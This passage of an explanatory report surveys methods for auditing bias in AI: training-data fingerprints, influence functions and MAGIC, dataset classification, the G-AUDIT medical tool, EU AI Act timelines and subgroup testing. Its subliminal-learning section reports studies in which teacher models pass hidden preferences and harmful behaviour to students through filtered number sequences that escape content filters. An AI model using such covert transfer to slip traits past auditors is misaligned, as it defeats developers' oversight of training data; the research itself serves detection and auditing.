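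Mansour and Heckel then took three base models, each trained by its developer on a single corpus: RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu. Each model wrote 8,192 passages starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original web text matched 89.15% of these passages to the right corpus, close to its 89.76% accuracy on real passages. These corpora are easier to tell apart than the first three. The classifier had never seen text written by the models, so it could not have learned their individual quirks and must have recognised properties of the corpora that the models had reproduced.

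Mansour and Heckel generated text from two models trained on known mixtures of sources, such as books, code and Wikipedia, and classified each passage by source. The resulting proportions were close to the true ones for most sources, although the classifier confused C4 with the larger web collection that contains it. An auditor could use this method when a developer does not disclose its training data, but would need samples of the candidate sources. The method is also less reliable when two corpora mix the same sources in different proportions.

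An earlier version of the study called these differences "bias", the usual word in research on image datasets. Mansour and Heckel changed it to "fingerprints" because readers might think of gender or racial bias. The new word is better, because the experiment shows that training passes on formatting, vocabulary and subject matter, but it did not measure whether training passes on prejudice to the same degree.

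A recognisable feature of a model's writing may also come from random choices in training rather than the content of its data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models of the same size on the same 100 billion tokens and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text in 46.1% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance. When only the initial parameters differed, its accuracy was 39.9%. For six public models trained on different data, accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 16.7% by chance, though these models also differed in design and training settings. If one model is slightly more biased than another, a researcher should therefore retrain both with several seeds before attributing the difference to the data.

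### Estimating the influence of individual texts

Training data attribution aims to identify the passages responsible for a particular output. The direct way is to delete a passage, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for billions of passages would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

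Give every training example i a weight w_i, so that training minimises the weighted sum of the losses, Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ). A weight of 1 means the example counts normally, and 0 means it is absent. Let m(θ) be the number the auditor wants to explain, such as the log-odds of "he" over "she" after the words "The engineer said that". At the minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing one example upsets this balance, and the parameters move until the remaining gradients cancel again. For a small change, calculus gives

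change in m after removing example i ≈ ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ)

The last term, ∇ℓ_i(θ), is the gradient of the removed example's loss, which is now missing from the balance. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in every direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the missing gradient into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The first term, ∇m(θ), converts that movement into a change in m.

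The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Suppose the parameter θ is fitted to 100 numbers by minimising the sum of ½(θ − x_i)², which makes it their average, and that average is 5. The Hessian of the sum is 100. If one of the numbers is 15, its gradient is 5 − 15 = −10, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the average by −10/100 = −0.100. The true change is −10/99, or about −0.101.

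A language model's Hessian is far too large to compute. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with seven billion parameters has a Hessian with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing it would take about 200 million terabytes, and the work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width. The formula also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. A deep network's loss has a more complicated shape, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum.

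Two widely used methods approximate the calculation to make it feasible. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and describes its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. TRAK compresses each example's gradient into a short list of random combinations of its entries, which leaves a much smaller matrix to invert. It then averages the results over several trained models.

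*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes how m depends on each example's weight w_i without using the Hessian. The method works backwards through an actual training run, starting from the final parameters. For each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the model's next state, and how that state affected m. Adding up an example's contributions over all steps gives its exact influence on m for very small changes in its weight. The method then assumes that removing the example completely has a proportional effect.

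To test MAGIC, the researchers removed random parts of the training data, retrained the model each time, and compared the predicted losses on test examples with the actual losses. They scored each method by rank correlation, where 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, while existing methods scored about 0.25. On a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because the effect of a large removal is no longer proportional to the amount removed.

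These results are impressive, but they don't yet enable an auditor to trace a social bias. The language experiments covered fine-tuning, but the web text that Thaler and colleagues studied is used in pre-training, an earlier and much larger stage. The researchers also removed examples at random, while an auditor would want to remove texts that share a suspected pattern. The effects of removing such texts mostly add up in one direction, so the total change could be too large for a proportional estimate to be accurate.

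MAGIC also needs a complete record of the training run, and developers may have to modify their training so that small changes in the data have smooth effects. Explaining one number takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This is less than the alternatives need for a single output, but more than they need for many. Because m can be any number computed from the model, an auditor could use the average gender gap over many occupations and run the calculation only once.

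Ilyas and Engstrom also separate two questions that attribution can address. A developer planning the next model wants to know what would happen if the company trained it again without certain texts. A new run would usually start from different parameters and see the data in a different order, so a method can at best predict the average result. If f is the result of one run and f̂ the prediction, the expected squared error is

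E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

Better attribution can shrink the first term, but no method changes the second, which is the variation between runs. Someone harmed by a particular model, however, wants to know how certain texts affected that model. To answer this, the researchers fix the initial parameters and the data order, which makes the second term zero.

The two answers can differ a lot. Biderman and colleagues point out that data used later in training has more influence on the final model, so the same passage may matter a great deal in one run and little in another. They also complain that published work often confuses the two questions. Anyone who attributes a bias to certain texts should therefore state which question they are answering.

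### Traits with no visible trace in the data

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models have written. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, and called this subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises their main experiment, in which Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. The team removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it named owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers fine-tuned to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the team filtered out numbers with negative associations.

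*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which the students were trained only on number sequences. The teacher received a few three-digit numbers and continued the sequence. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples. To measure a student's preference, the researchers asked it 50 questions 100 times each.

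Ordinary prose can have the same effect. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models with a preference for a particular animal paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the dolphin-preferring teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's, and the increase for eagles was 11.1 points. The effects for wolves and elephants were below 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults about the preferred animals, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. Someone reading those paraphrases would have expected the opposite bias, but the students' preference still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

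An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of every token the teacher writes, including digits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the transfer of preferences to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevented the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction works much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's output gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing, the transfer almost disappeared.

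Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned their student models with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained every parameter. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same standing instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA.

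The part about LoRA has not held up. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, obtained the effect with add-ons of every size and with full fine-tuning after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed it with full fine-tuning. The dependence on the prompt is a separate finding, and it means an auditor who tests a student with the wrong prompt may miss the trait.

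Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same model. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose training histories they knew. They compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical gain among those students.

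| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared origin, but it is much stronger and more reliable with one. This matters because developers often train a model on text from an earlier version of itself.

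Tang and colleagues also checked how much of the signal lies in simple counts. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a sequence. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. An auditor could in principle detect such a skew by comparing the data with numbers from an unbiased teacher, but could not tell from the skew that the bias involved owls.

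Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to social bias. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the teachers always liked the animal, so the student may have learned only to mention it more often. Similarly, a student trained by a teacher hostile to a social group might learn to mention the group more often without becoming hostile to it. In the closest case so far, from *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned to switch to French after a female name by training on number sequences that contained neither names nor French. One version used 90,000 sequences, along with the teacher's scores for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. Another used 4.5 million sequences without the scores.

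Because filtering the text is not enough, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote it and testing that model, the teacher, for unwanted traits. The test may need to be broad, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found systematic transfer between related traits. A teacher's measured bias also only imperfectly predicts how much bias it passes on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at either the beginning or the end. The two kinds of teacher were about equally biased, but those trained with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of the preference. An auditor may therefore need to examine the teacher's own training data too.

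## Auditing a dataset before training

Auditors can measure many faults in a dataset before training, though no filter reliably catches a trait that leaves no visible trace in the text. An auditor lists the recorded attributes of each example, such as the hospital, camera, date and patient's age, then measures how well each one predicts the label and whether a network could detect it in the input. An attribute that is both predictive and detectable is a possible shortcut, and the developer must decide whether to rebalance the data, collect more or exclude some. The simplest version of this audit ignores the label and tests only whether a network can detect which dataset an example came from.

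### Telling image collections apart

If two datasets were both fair samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell from an image which one it came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* by taking 1,000 images from each of 12 object recognition datasets and training a simple classifier to identify the source. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some of this reflects deliberate choices, since some datasets concentrate on street scenes and others on single objects. But when they cropped images from five datasets to show only a car, a classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

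These differences between datasets affected recognition. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above the rest, was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on much larger collections: YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned web images) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from a public web archive). They trained a modern network on a million images from each. It identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, with unlimited time to browse the training images, averaged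 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He also trained a network to distinguish three random sets drawn from a single collection. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

High accuracy therefore proves that the collections differ, and that at most one of them can be a fair sample of any given population. It does not show which one, or whether the difference matters. For two datasets of equal size, the best possible accuracy is

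accuracy = ½ + ½D, where D = ½ Σ_x |p_A(x) − p_B(x)|

Here p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the frequencies of image x in the two datasets. If 70% of A's images and 50% of B's show outdoor scenes, and the datasets otherwise match, D is 0.2 and the best accuracy is 60%. If the datasets show exactly the same things but every image in B has a small logo added, D is 1 and the best accuracy is 100%.

Low accuracy at telling datasets apart does not show that they are unbiased, because datasets with the same gap are hard to distinguish. Liu and He's lowest accuracy for three datasets, 62.8%, came from a combination that included DataComp and LAION, which both draw on the same web archive. Comparing datasets with each other is a substitute for comparing them with the world. Torralba and Efros point out that the direct comparison would need a sample of the world, which would be another dataset that might have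 its own biases.

### Content or image resolution

The network's 84.7% accuracy could come from what the pictures show or from technical traces, such as those left by compression. Liu and He tried to disrupt these traces by altering colours, adding noise and blurring the images. Accuracy was still between 75% and 81%, so they concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that this overlooked the original size of the images. The three collections differ in typical image size, and resizing an image to the 224 × 224 pixels a network expects leaves faint marks that depend on its original size. They trained three networks of different designs to tell the collections apart, which the networks did with 84% to 87% accuracy, and then gave them computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. When the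 textures measured 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. Resolution can therefore strongly influence how a network classifies an image that contains little other information.

To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained to respond the same way to different crops and scales of a picture. They sorted the images into three clusters by DINOv2's activations, without using source labels, and then paired clusters with collections in the way that gave the most matches. Only 47% of images were in the cluster paired with their own collection. They concluded that most of the apparent difference in content disappears.

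That conclusion goes too far, because clustering picks out the broadest divisions among images, perhaps people, products and landscapes, and misses finer differences, such as weddings in one collection and street portraits in another. The researchers got similar results with up to ten clusters, but ten categories are few for web photographs.

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) tested content more directly by replacing every image with a reduced version and training a new classifier on the result.

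| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

Captions carry hardly any trace of an image's resolution, yet they identified the image's collection nearly twice as often as guessing would. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and people, and DataComp had more digital graphics. The collections therefore differ in content, and resolution makes them even easier to tell apart. The experiments do not show how much content and resolution each contribute to the 84.7%, because a network that has both cues can use either.

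Models also reproduce these differences. Zeng and colleagues trained one image generator on each collection, and a classifier told the generated pictures apart with 77.6% accuracy.

Zech and colleagues' network for recognising hospitals was in effect a dataset classification test, and its score was nearly perfect. That score could not show whether the hospital predicted pneumonia, which an auditor can find out only by comparing the pneumonia labels across hospitals.

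### Scoring attributes with G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper was first a preprint, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it in 2026. G-AUDIT checks each recorded attribute A against both the label and the input, and gives it two scores.

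Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label Y. It is based on mutual information:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about the label before anything else is known. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, about 10% of images show pneumonia, so H(Y) is 0.477 bits. Knowing the hospital system lowers the uncertainty by about a third, to 0.322 bits. The difference of 0.155 bits is the mutual information. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust their scores for chance, because an attribute with many possible values will match some labels by accident.

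Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute A from the input X. The researchers divide the data into several parts, train a network to predict A using all but one of them, and apply it to the remaining part. They repeat this until every example has a prediction, Â, from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between A and Â.

The diagnosis can distort this score. If cancer is more common in older patients, a network can guess a patient's age partly by recognising cancer. When the disease affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train a separate age predictor for each diagnosis. They skip this step when the label is a consequence of the input, because it could create a false association. For example, suppose injury and disease are unrelated among patients in general, but both can be fatal. Among patients who died, those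 without injuries are more likely to have had a disease.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high both on predicting the label and on being detectable in the input. An image classifier could not use blood type as a shortcut if it left no trace in the picture, even if it predicted the diagnosis. A watermark unrelated to the diagnosis would be easy to detect, but using it would not lower the network's loss.

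### Why the year of a photograph outranked the patient's age

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, each labeled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
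| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Age has about two-thirds of the utility of the year, but the network could barely infer it from a close-up of skin. The year and the image size have no medical connection with cancer, but they rank highest because they can indicate which camera and clinic an image came from. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how this happens in a dataset from two clinics with different cameras. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, while the other was a general practice with far fewer cases, so a network could learn to associate one camera with cancer. The ISIC networks could infer the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image, which fits Saleknia and Sabokrou's finding that resizing leaves traces.

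Even a utility of 0.05 is enough to matter. If half the images were malignant, a simple mark that agreed with the label in 63% of all the images would have a utility of about 0.05.

To express the risk in more familiar terms, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how often it agreed with the label. They trained a classifier on each version and tested each classifier twice, once with the mark related to the label as in training and once with the mark indicating the wrong label in every image. When the mark's utility matched the values measured for the real attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, would mean that the classifier ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one in 70% of pairs instead of 90%.

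This is an estimate of the worst case for one attribute, not a forecast. It assumes that the network can always detect the mark and that the relationship reverses completely, though moving to a new clinic would more often only weaken it. But the estimate does not cover several shortcuts failing at once, which could also happen.

Skin colour's utility of zero means that it did not predict the diagnosis in this dataset, so a network would gain little from using it as a shortcut. A network could still be less accurate on some skin colours than on others. Suppose a dataset has 9,800 images of light skin and 200 of dark skin, and 20% of each are malignant. The utility of skin colour is exactly zero, but the network trains on 1,960 images of cancer on light skin and only 40 on dark skin.

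Utility can also be low when a small group is strongly associated with a label, because it is an average over the whole dataset. If 1% of images show dark skin and all of these are benign, while 30% of the other images are malignant, the mutual information is only about 0.005 bits. A network could still learn that dark skin means no cancer. An auditor should therefore calculate utility and also count the examples for every combination of group and label.

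Unequal accuracy can also arise through an attribute correlated with race or sex. Drenkow and colleagues audited medical notes that researchers had labelled for stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But the specialties included obstetrics and gynaecology, where all the patients were women, and paediatrics, where about 95% were Black. A model that relied only on the specialty could therefore still perform differently by race or sex.

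### Choosing what to rebalance, collect or exclude

An attribute can score high on both measures without being a fault in the data. Lesion size, for example, might do so because it is a real sign of disease, so Drenkow and colleagues leave the decision to people who know the field. The scores also cannot show that a trained network will use the attribute, but an audit of 34,386 intensive care records gives some evidence that they are a useful guide. The attributes with high detectability were mostly the ones that researchers could recover from the activations of a network trained to predict death. Many of these were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, which may reflect a hospital's routines as much as a patient's condition.

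Deleting an attribute from the records does not stop a network from using it as a shortcut if the network can detect it in the image. Cropping out a visible mark helps only if the rest of the image does not reveal the attribute. In the pneumonia X-rays, most regions of the image revealed the hospital.

Rebalancing the dataset so that each label has the same frequency at every value of the attribute is more reliable, but it can require discarding or collecting many images. To lower Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate to the 1.2% at NIH without adding images, a developer would have to discard about 14,200 of Mount Sinai's 14,500 images with pneumonia. Collecting more images without pneumonia from Mount Sinai, or more with pneumonia from NIH, would preserve the existing data but take time and money.

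Mixing sources can help or harm. Liu and He trained networks without labels on each of six image collections and on an equal mixture of all six, keeping the total number of images the same. The mixture gave the lowest average loss across the collections. But mixing data from two hospital systems gave the pneumonia detector its shortcut. Liu and He used no labels in training, so their networks could not learn to predict a label from an image's source. A developer who combines labelled datasets should first check that each label is about equally common in all of them.

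### What an audit of the data can miss

G-AUDIT can score only attributes that someone has recorded. According to ICT&health, one of the two skin clinics often placed a ruler in its photographs to track a lesion's growth, so a network could learn to associate rulers with cancer. Rulers are not among the seven attributes in the table. Even experts overlook attributes, as Liu and He did with image size. A dataset classification test can reveal a difference that nobody has listed, but only if that difference separates one source from another. Neither method can detect a label that measures the wrong thing, such as medical cost instead of need.

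Individually harmless attributes can also combine into a shortcut. Suppose one clinic uses rulers for all of its malignant lesions and none of its benign ones, and another does the opposite. If the clinics are the same size and half of each clinic's lesions are malignant, neither the ruler nor the clinic predicts the diagnosis alone, so each has a utility of zero. Together they determine it completely. Twenty yes-or-no attributes form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size, too many to check by hand. An auditor can catch some of these shortcuts by training a small model to predict the label from all the recorded attributes at once.

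Text used to train language models is harder to audit. Web pages rarely come with a list of attributes, and the label is the next word, so it changes at every position. One person reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need well over 10,000 years to read the three trillion tokens of Dolma. Sampling finds common patterns but misses rare ones. If something occurs in one document in a million, a corpus of a billion documents contains about a thousand examples, but a random sample of 10,000 documents has only about a 1% chance of including one. Automated searches can cover a whole corpus, but someone has to specify what to look for. All these methods require access to the data, which most language model developers do not give to outsiders.

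### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to examine the training, validation and testing data for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also identify gaps in the data. The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" and gives outside researchers no right to see the data.

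As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

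One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would help developers show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

Nobody can calculate the utility of race, or count examples by race, without knowing the race of the people in the data, and EU law restricts the use of such information. The July regulation also adds Article 4a, which allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists some of the conditions: synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the developer must protect the sensitive data with state-of-the-art security and delete them once it has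 corrected the bias. The permission extends to other AI systems and to organisations that use high-risk systems. According to the regulation's recitals, it should apply before the duties in Article 10 do, so that developers can start checking their data in advance.

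## Testing a trained model across groups and conditions

An audit of the data shows which cues a network could have learned. An auditor has to test the trained model to find out whether those cues affect its answers. The three main tests require only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs, so outsiders can use them on a commercial product.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What a difference shows |
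|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | Labelled cases from every group | The model serves one group worse, for whatever reason |
| Matched inputs | Pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute | The attribute affects the output |
| Added cue | A suspected cue and a way to insert or remove it | The cue affects the output |

### Error rates by group

The auditor first has to decide which errors to count. Suppose the auditor tests a disease detector on 1,000 patients from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 patients in each group are ill. The detector misses 10 ill patients and raises 40 false alarms in group A, and it misses 40 ill patients and raises 10 false alarms in group B. The overall error rate is 5% in both groups, but the detector misses 10% of the ill patients in A and 40% in B.

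A gap in error rates between groups is not enough to identify its cause. A model might be wrong on 5% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, regardless of group. If 20% of group A's cases and 60% of group B's are hard, its error rate is 9% for A and 17% for B. The gap still matters to the people in group B, but the remedy may be better images of them rather than a different model.

The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of face analysis. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used three commercial products to classify each person's gender. Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 re-audit, *Actionable Auditing*, tested newer versions of the products on the same photographs.

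| Product | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The re-audit also covered two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. These error rates suggest that public criticism pushed the first three companies to act, though five companies are too few to prove it. Those three companies also knew about the first audit's photographs, so their products may have improved less on other faces.

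Speech recognition has a similar problem with accents. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. They dispute the common assumption that larger, newer models steadily close the gaps between accents. Developers may not notice these gaps, because only 7 of the 24 families of English benchmarks in their technical reports took different varieties of English into account, though mainstream US English was always included.

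### What buyers of medical AI can find out

In November 2024, Walston, Takita and colleagues collected peer-reviewed studies of commercial radiology products for their review, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting* (2026). They found 545 studies on 252 products, according to *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, Osaka Metropolitan University's summary of the review. Only 77 of the studies, on 52 products, both described the patients' demographics and gave results by group. Such reporting had not become more common over time. A hospital choosing one of the other 200 products could not find results by group in these studies, though manufacturers may hold unpublished ones.

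The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan with results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of the 20 products had results broken down by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a detector of lung nodules, had a sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon's. It produced 1.3 to 2.0 false alarms per patient, depending on the manufacturer.

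An overall figure puts only a loose limit on how badly a product can perform for one group. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients who have the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity for the group is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

The formula covers the extreme case in which every missed patient belongs to the group. In the studies that Walston and colleagues collected, average sensitivity was 84% and women made up 47% of patients on average, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. If a group makes up 10% of the patients with the disease, a model could miss every patient in the group and still have an overall sensitivity of 90%.

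### How many cases a comparison needs

Results by group are useful only if the groups are large enough. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% in one group and 15% in another. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

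Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The constant 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, n is about 686. Larger gaps need far fewer cases, and about 20 per group are enough to distinguish error rates of 1% and 35%, roughly the contrast in *Gender Shades*.

The number of cases needed grows quickly when the auditor combines attributes. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and ten hospitals make 2 × 5 × 6 × 10 = 600 combinations. At 686 cases each, the audit needs about 412,000 cases. If the audit measures missed diagnoses, only patients with the disease count, so at a prevalence of 10% the total rises to about 4.1 million patients.

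An auditor who makes hundreds of comparisons needs even more cases. Even if the model performed equally well for everyone, 600 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about 30 false alarms. A standard correction divides the 5% risk among all 600 comparisons, which raises the requirement to about 2,000 cases per combination, or 1.2 million in all.

Testing each attribute separately needs far fewer cases. Each case counts towards one sex, one age band, one ethnic group and one hospital, so 6,860 cases could be enough if they are spread evenly. But this can miss a failure that affects only a combination of attributes. If a model is wrong for 25% of young women and old men and 5% of young men and old women, and the four groups are equally large, its error rate is 15% for women, men, the young and the old. A sensible compromise is to test single attributes first, then a short list of combinations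 chosen in advance because there is reason to worry about them.

Existing studies are often too small even for much simpler comparisons. Walston and colleagues applied the same formula to products that detect tuberculosis. To tell a sensitivity of 85% from one of 95%, a study needs about 140 tuberculosis patients of each sex. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, that requires about 1,400 patients of each sex. One study had 1,232 patients in total, including 132 with tuberculosis. By this standard, 67% of the tuberculosis datasets were at risk of being too small to compare men with women.

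### Changing one attribute at a time

In a matched test, the auditor gives the model two inputs that are identical except for one attribute, such as the name on a job application. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, because any consistent difference in the outputs must come from the attribute.

Testing the same applications under two names takes fewer cases than comparing different applicants, because only the name differs within each pair. Suppose a model accepts 500 of 1,000 applications under one name and 470 under another. If the two sets came from different applicants, a gap of 3 percentage points could easily be chance. But if they are the same applications, the auditor can count the decisions that changed. Perhaps 40 applications were accepted only under the first name and 10 only under the second. If the name had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally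 likely, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The auditor should report both counts, since 25 changes in each direction would leave the acceptance rate the same even though changing the name changed the decision on 50 applications.

Linguists have long used a version of this method, the matched-guise test, to study attitudes to accents. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues gave AI models identical recordings of native speakers with pictures of different people. For the English recordings, most of the closed models labelled the accent non-native when the picture showed an Asian person. Only the picture changed, so it must have caused the difference.

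In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), the evidence for accent bias was mixed and depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers. They gave audio models the same words in six accents, across 2,880 interactions, and used a language model to grade the answers. One model, LFM2-Audio, scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness with an Eastern European accent than with a Southern British one. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap between accents was 0.14. The answers were about equally respectful, with 88% of comparisons ending in a tie, so a test for rudeness would have missed the difference in helpfulness. But when the grader picked the best and worst answer from each of 238 sets, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream US English. The grader picked the answer to the Eastern European accent as worst 52 times, compared with about 40 expected by chance.

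*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine audio models were fairly robust to the speaker's demographic traits on multiple-choice questions, and that the order of the options affected them more. In one set of English results, accuracy ranged from 78.75% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices of both genders, while reversing the options lowered it by up to 5.25 points. This is compatible with the study of requests for advice, because a multiple-choice question leaves less room for an accent to influence the answer. An auditor should use the kind of task that the product will perform.

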